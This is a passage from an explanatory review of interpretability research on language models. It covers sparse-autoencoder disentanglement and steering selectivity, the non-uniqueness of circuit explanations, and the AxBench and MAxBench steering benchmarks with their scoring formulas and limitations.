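For instance, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is a fantasy sentence in the active voice and past tense, with negative sentiment. The training set has 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. By default the concepts vary independently. To imitate a correlated pair like country and language, the researchers set the correlation between science sentences and positive sentiment to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. They kept the test sentences uncorrelated, so a feature that relied on the correlation would lose accuracy.

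The study used activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to compare linear probes with four kinds of autoencoder: ReLU, top-k, SpADE and sparse shift autoencoders. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about the shape a concept takes. Sparse shift autoencoders train on the difference between the activations of two sentences, and under certain conditions this provably identifies the concepts that changed.

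To measure detection, the researchers picked, for each value of a concept, such as "past", the single feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it in the training data. They then measured that feature's correlation on the test sentences and averaged over concepts. This average is called the mean correlation coefficient, and a perfect set of features would score 1.

Probes did far better than the other methods until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9, though their scores began to decline after 0.5. Sparse shift and top-k autoencoders did best among the unsupervised methods, and the sparse shift scores stayed level even at a correlation of 1, as the theory predicts. Published autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences. This makes it a little less likely that MIB's autoencoders did badly only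 because nobody had trained them on city prompts.

The autoencoders' scores were well short of 1, apparently because each concept was spread over many features. The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most features helped to predict only one concept, but low on completeness, which measures whether a single feature is enough to predict a concept. Adding more features to a probe generally stopped helping much after about ten.

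**Steering.** These results would lead one to expect that changing a feature affects only its own concept. To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest value in the training data. They added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log odds of every concept changed. They define

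selectivity = (size of the change in the target) / (total size of the changes in all values of the other concepts)

A score of 1 means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. The table shows the average over features, with the best feature in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
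| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

In every row, the side effects of an average feature added up to more than its intended effect. For a science feature, the denominator of the selectivity score adds up side effects on seven values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.3 means that the average side effect is about half the size of the intended effect, which is still far from isolating a concept.

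Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in two of the six comparisons and raised it in the other four. Correlated training data therefore can't be the main reason the autoencoders' features had side effects.

The researchers also checked whether the features interfere with one another by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1. For example, if the science feature raises the log odds of "positive" by 1 and the sentiment feature raises them by 3, using both raises them by 4. The two features don't interact, but the science feature still changes the sentiment. So evidence that two features occupy separate parts of the activation isn't enough to show that steering can change either concept alone.

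The feature that best detects a concept may not be the one through which the model uses it, so the researchers repeated the steering with features chosen for their effect on the last-layer probes. The intended effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

The steering results are good evidence that a feature can appear to track one concept when read and still have wide side effects when changed, but they are weaker evidence about why. The researchers know which concepts are in each sentence, but not how Pythia or Gemma represents them. They also varied the correlation between concepts only in the autoencoders' training text. The language models had already learned from ordinary text, in which science writing may well use the passive more often than fantasy does. Some side effects could therefore come from associations the language models had already learned, just as a model might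 associate a country with its language.

The intervention is also harsher than a swap, because five times the highest observed value is well outside the model's normal range. Changing only one feature puts the method at a disadvantage when a concept is spread over ten. A direct comparison with RAVEL would swap groups of features between generated sentences and include DAS, which this study didn't test. Mueller, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that four categorical concepts in a narrow range of sentences can't show how often steering fails in practice.

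### When several answers pass the same test

All of this assumes that there is one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. They use the statistical term "identifiable" for an explanation that is the only one to meet the chosen criteria.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then outputs 1 if either is true. These algorithms give the same outputs but have different intermediate variables, so they are different claims about what happens inside the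 network.

Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate variables. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different ways in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting them. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

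Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search started from an algorithm, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started from circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal way of fitting an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

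A language model has to do far more than four things at once, which might leave less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are very different from language models, though they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Later work on real models gives a mixed picture:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds structurally different circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits were functionally interchangeable, which would make the choice between them less important.
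- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits in its own tests were not interchangeable.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines small groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The last result is mildly encouraging for RAVEL, which keeps only the cities and prompts on which a model is most accurate. But all three papers study circuits or neurons, so they don't show how many different subspaces could pass a country swap.

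Selecting circuits for both accuracy and small size still leaves many incompatible ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two smallest explanations, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

Whether this matters depends on what the feature is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only needs to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do so. If editing either of two subspaces changes Paris's country and nothing else, either will work for steering the answer. For monitoring, the choice may matter a great deal, because the model's answer could change through one subspace while the monitor tracks only the other.

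Non-identifiability also limits what researchers can establish with a planted network. InterpBench's strictness loss rules out many rival circuits by making the components outside the planned circuit irrelevant to the output. The loss doesn't determine how a variable is represented inside its component, so a method that finds a different subspace from the one the researcher intended isn't necessarily wrong.

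A tester can at least look for rival subspaces by fitting DAS several times from different random starts and comparing the results. Two unrelated subspaces of 512 directions in Llama-3.1's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about an eighth on average, measured as the share of the squared length of a direction in one subspace that falls inside the other. If the fitted subspaces overlap much more than that, the fits are at least partly finding the same subspace. If they barely overlap and all of them pass on new cities, more than one subspace can be used to change the country, and a high score doesn't show which of them the model normally uses.

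## Testing concepts that have many values

RAVEL and MIB swap a feature between cities to test whether it holds each city's country. A researcher might instead want to know where a model represents countries as a topic, meaning the region of activation space where its activations lie just before it writes about any country. France and Japan would then correspond to different parts of the same region.

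An intervention that should produce "some country" has no single right answer, so a swap doesn't suit this question. The tester needs to know whether every point in the region leads to text about a country, and whether the points together cover all countries, not just France. Appapogu and colleagues call these properties exclusivity and completeness, and they built MAxBench to try to measure both.

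### AxBench and its three judged scores

MAxBench builds on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. *AxBench* steered two Gemma-2 models towards 500 concepts while they answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

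Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741. ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from labelled examples, scored 0.543, the highest of the methods that AxBench classes as steering. Using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and using SAE features scored 0.165.

Wu and colleagues also picked the SAE feature that best detected each concept in labelled text. This raised the detection score (AUROC) from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

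They attribute part of the poor result for SAEs to the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features with tags from Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, SAE features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. However, their procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result shows that SAEs can steer towards concepts for which they have a good feature. This is easier than covering a list of concepts that someone else has chosen.

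### Fitting a region for countries

MAxBench has six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. It covers thirty countries, five from each of six continents. For each country, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end in its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The model being tested processes each sentence without its last word, and the methods use the activation at the last remaining token.

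RAVEL uses activations from the name of a city. MAxBench uses activations from the point where the next word should be a country, so the region found there may have more to do with producing a country's name than with representing which country a city is in.

Appapogu and colleagues fit every method on ten incomplete versions of the data. Five leave out a whole category, such as all African countries, and five leave out individual countries from across continents. A good region should still lead to the countries left out of the fitting. For days and years, the incomplete versions leave out some of the values.

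They compare ten methods, which assume five different shapes.

| Shape | Points it contains | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | multiples of one vector | mean difference, ReFT-r1 |
| Linear subspace | combinations of several vectors, starting from zero | the SAE features that best detect the concept |
| Affine subspace | a centre plus combinations of several vectors | PCA, factor analysis, linear probe, low-rank probe, pairwise mean differences |
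| Mixture of Gaussians | a cloud around one of many centres | mixture of factor analyzers |
| Curve | positions along a smooth line | spline fitting |

The affine methods differ in how they choose the vectors. The pairwise mean differences method, for example, averages the activations for each country, subtracts the averages from one another in pairs, and keeps the main directions among the differences. All five methods use the average of the concept's activations as the centre, or offset.

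### Steering with points from the region

For an affine subspace, MAxBench draws a random point

s = Lz + b

where b is the centre, the columns of L are the k directions, and z is a list of k random numbers from a normal distribution around zero. For a direction or a linear subspace, b is zero. Appapogu and colleagues try k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and set the spread of z so that as many points as possible have a length within the range of real activations. For a curve, they pick a random position along it.

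The model then answers an everyday instruction while the intervention moves its activation h towards the point:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

A grid search sets the strength α, which decreases as the answer gets longer so that the model can go back to following the instruction. If h is (0, 4), s is (12, 8) and α is 0.5, the new activation is (6, 6).

This intervention multiplies all of h by 1 − α, including whatever h held about the instruction, so nothing of h would be left at α = 1. The swap in RAVEL is more selective because it changes only the feature.

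Appapogu and colleagues use five instructions for tuning and five others for testing. They use thirty points for each test instruction, which gives 150 answers per region.

### Four scores and their harmonic mean

A language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, judges the answers. It gives each one three scores from 0 to 2:

- **Concept.** An answer about travelling to Japan gets 2. One that mentions turkey as food gets 1, because the word is there but doesn't mean the country. An answer with no country-related word gets 0.
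- **Fluency.** Readable English gets 2, one limited defect gets 1, and seriously garbled text gets 0.
- **Instruction.** An answer gets 2 if it could be the start of a proper response, even if its facts are wrong.

The fourth score, diversity, belongs to all 150 answers together. The judge lists every country they mention and assigns each to a continent. MAxBench then computes the Shannon entropy of both lists, which is zero when every mention is the same and highest when the mentions are spread evenly:

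H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of mentions that go to one country or one continent. MAxBench divides each entropy by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which scales it to between 0 and 1. There are 7 possibilities for continents, including an extra category called "other". For concepts without a short complete list of members, MAxBench uses the number of answers, 150, instead. The diversity score is the sum of the two scaled entropies.

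Suppose the answers mention France twice, and Japan and Egypt once each. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for both countries and continents, so both entropies are 1.04. Dividing by log 7 for continents and log 150 for countries gives 0.53 and 0.21, which add up to a diversity score of 0.74.

A high diversity score doesn't require the steering to work often. If only five of the 150 answers named a country, each on a different continent, diversity would still be about 1.15. It therefore means little without the concept score, and MAxBench combines all four:

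MAxBench score = 4 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/diversity)

For a single mean-difference direction in Gemma-3-1B, the four scores are 0.63, 1.33, 1.42 and 1.42. Their reciprocals add up to 3.75, so the harmonic mean is 1.07, compared with an ordinary mean of 1.20. (The published figure is 1.04, presumably because Appapogu and colleagues compute the score for each concept and version of the data before averaging.)

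Because MAxBench uses a harmonic mean, an unsteered model would score much lower on it than on the Disentangle score, where it gets about half the maximum. For example, if the model scored 2 for fluency, 2 for instruction, 1 for diversity and 0.1 for concept, its MAxBench score would be 0.33. These numbers are invented because Appapogu and colleagues don't include an unsteered model among their baselines. They should include one, since the judge counts words like "national" and "border" as references to countries, and some ordinary answers will contain them.

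The order of averaging also matters. Suppose half the answers name a country in garbled text, and the other half are fluent but name none. Every answer fails, yet the average concept and fluency scores are both 1, so the MAxBench score can still be fairly good. AxBench avoids this by computing the harmonic mean for each answer. Appapogu and colleagues also report this per-answer score. For pairwise mean differences in Gemma-3-1B, it is 1.22, well below the MAxBench score of 1.59, so quite a few answers must have done well on one scale and badly on another.

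### Why the centre matters so much

The table shows MAxBench scores averaged over the six concepts. It leaves out the curve, which Appapogu and colleagues tested only on days of the week.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five affine methods (range) | 1.54–1.59 | 1.22–1.26 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.35–1.45 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
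| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Mean-difference direction | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Top SAE features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The affine methods did better than single directions and SAE features in every model. But in Llama-3.1-8B, their lead over SAE features was at most 0.11, while the standard deviations across concepts and versions of the data were 0.3 to 0.5.

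Most of the advantage comes from the centre. When Appapogu and colleagues set the centre to zero and kept the same directions, scores fell in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the concept's mean scored 1.39 without any fitted directions.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose an activation's first number is about 12 when the model is about to name a country and about 0 otherwise, and its second number determines which country. The centre of the country activations is (12, 5). Pairwise mean differences subtracts one country's average from another's, which cancels the shared 12 and leaves only the direction (0, 1). With the centre added back, a typical point is (12, 8), which is still in the country region. Without it, every point has a first number of 0. The points still vary in the number that distinguishes France from Japan, but nothing in them indicates that the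 topic is countries.

Shafran and colleagues make a similar distinction when steering with their mixture of factor analyzers. They treat a region's centre as an absolute location and move the activation towards it, but treat the directions inside the region as displacements and add them to the activation.

A mean-difference direction should be able to avoid this problem. In the drawing, it is the difference between country text and other text, or (1, 0), which points at the country region. But MAxBench draws its multiples of the direction from a normal distribution around zero, so half the points should lie on the opposite side, at places like (−13, 0), and push the model away from countries. AxBench instead adds a chosen amount of the direction to the activation. Appapogu and colleagues also tried addition but rejected it because the answers kept returning to a few members of the concept.

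SAE features have the same handicap. A feature's activity is never negative, but by MAxBench's description, half the sampled multiples of each feature's direction are negative. The low scores for directions and SAE features therefore reflect the sampling rule as well as the shape, and the test would be worth repeating with only positive multiples.

A centre and one direction were mostly enough for the affine methods. Their scores barely changed between one direction and sixteen, with slight gains for some concepts. The results therefore also don't show that a concept with many values needs many dimensions.

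In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the mean were also about as diverse as points from the affine methods, at 1.53 compared with 1.49 to 1.55. The diversity score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model tells countries apart. The fitted directions helped mainly by making the answers mention the concept more reliably.

The other three models show that the centre isn't sufficient. In these models, random points around the centre scored only 0.31 to 0.63, and fluency fell to 0.64 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.27 in Qwen-3.5-4B. This is plausible because a random point differs from the centre in thousands of directions, most of which probably have nothing to do with the concept.

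Another useful control would set the centre to the average activation of unrelated text. If that recovered much of the gain, the centre would be helping by keeping the points near real activations rather than by locating countries.

A simpler possible explanation for the mixture's uneven scores is that a single region may cover only part of a concept. MAxBench trains a mixture of 9,000 regions on general text and keeps only the region most specific to the concept, but Shafran and colleagues found that a broad concept is typically spread over several neighbouring regions. By contrast, the mixture as a whole did well on continent in MIB's swap test.

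### Countries that were not in the fitting data

Appapogu and colleagues checked whether a region extends beyond its examples by counting the countries in the answers that were missing from the fitting data. In Gemma-3-1B, the mixture produced 65 such instances, pairwise mean differences produced 36, and the mean-difference direction produced 11. The result for pairwise mean differences is the most interesting because that method uses only the listed countries, whereas the mixture learns its regions from general text.

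The count is encouraging, but Appapogu and colleagues don't report separately how often a region fitted without Africa leads to African countries. That figure would be stronger evidence of completeness than the total, which could consist mostly of neighbours of the countries in the list.

### Days of the week as a curve

The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a closed curve is a natural shape for them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages. The days formed a loop in the right order.

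They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. The model's preferred answer passed through the days in between when the activation followed the curve, but jumped between days that aren't next to each other when the activation followed a straight line. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be only 2.2 from the centre, where no day is particularly close.

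In MAxBench, the curve was only sometimes the best shape.

| Method, days of the week only | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best affine method | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Appapogu and colleagues write that the curve has the highest overall performance on days of the week when it includes all seven. That holds in Gemma-3-27B, where the curve also beat prompting. In Qwen-3.5-4B it was only 0.01 ahead of the best affine method, and in Llama-3.1-8B all five affine methods beat it. The comparison also favours the full curve, because some days were missing for the other methods.

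MAxBench's judge checks whether an answer mentions a day and how evenly the days are spread. It doesn't check whether a point between Monday and Tuesday leads to one of those two days, which is what the curve does best. A flat plane through the loop can therefore score well even if it puts the days in no useful order.

The method also can't yet handle countries, since a curve needs its values in a sequence.

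### Steering against prompting

Prompting scored highest in all the larger models. MAxBench prompts the model to make countries the central subject and includes three worked examples that name countries such as Egypt, Peru and Japan. Gemma-3-1B often did not follow the prompt, and its concept score was 0.67. In the other three models, prompting had a concept score between 1.95 and 1.99, while the best affine method in Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.95.

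Jørgensen and Hansen remark that this comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is fair if the aim is to control the text, and prompting is the better choice for anyone who only wants answers about countries. But prompting doesn't locate a concept inside the model. Its high score shows that the larger models can write fluent, relevant text about many countries, so the low steering scores must come from the region, the layer or the way of intervening.

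Steering did have one advantage over prompting. In all three larger models, steering with pairwise mean differences spread answers more evenly over categories. In Gemma-3-27B, the category part of the diversity score was 0.81 for pairwise mean differences and 0.67 for prompting.

### Would any score fall if the language changed too?

Appapogu and colleagues define an exclusive region as one that contains no information unrelated to its concept. A country region that also contained information about language would not be exclusive. Whether MAxBench would detect this depends on its judge's instructions.

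If steering towards countries made the model answer partly in French, the concept score wouldn't fall. The instruction score probably wouldn't either, because the judge only checks whether the answer attempts the task. The fluency score might fall, since the judge has to mark down "a brief unexplained language switch". But a misspelt word would look the same in the results, so readers couldn't tell from the score that the region also held language.

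Now suppose the answer stays in English but is about languages. The judge counts "French" and "Japanese" as references to countries, and the diversity score converts them to France and Japan. An answer about learning French, Japanese and Portuguese could get full marks for concept and add three countries to the diversity score. A region that held languages but no countries could therefore do well on this test.

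The concept score measures how often points in the region lead to the concept. It falls if the region is in the wrong place or so large that many of its points lead elsewhere. It doesn't measure exclusivity, so it won't fall just because an answer about Japan also contains something unrelated. RAVEL's Iso score covers that case by checking attributes that should stay the same, but MAxBench has no equivalent.

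A partial remedy would take little work because the benchmark already has judges for six concepts. A tester could run the other five judges on the country answers and on an unsteered model's answers to see whether steering towards countries also adds animals or years. Language would need a new judge that distinguishes the Japanese language from Japan.

### One judge, five prompts and one layer

The language-model judge is another source of error. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges don't always agree with people, but don't report how often theirs does. The judge's instructions are also inconsistent in places. For example, an answer about a Jaguar car scores only 1 for the animal concept, because the word refers to a brand, but it counts as a big cat in the diversity score.

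With only five test instructions, one awkward instruction affects a fifth of the answers. The published standard deviations don't reflect the effect of the choice of instructions, because every concept and version of the data uses the same five. A ranking based on differences of a few hundredths, like the one among the affine methods, could easily change with other instructions.

The test also uses only one layer of each model, chosen partly because a published SAE was available for it. In RAVEL, the best layer for cities was very different from the best layer for other entities, so a fixed layer may favour some concepts over others. Using one layer also makes the four models hard to compare, since a lower score for one model may only mean that its layer was a worse choice.

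A method will return a region even for words that have nothing in common. Appapogu and colleagues did control for this more basic error by fitting the methods to unrelated nouns such as "door", "king" and "bread". In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for these nouns were low and rose with the number of directions, as expected if the nouns share no concept. In Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods in Qwen-3.5-4B, some of the real concepts scored lower than the random nouns. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that these concepts may have a shape that none of the methods can capture, or that the methods failed to find it. In either case, the scores for those concepts are not evidence that a method has located them.
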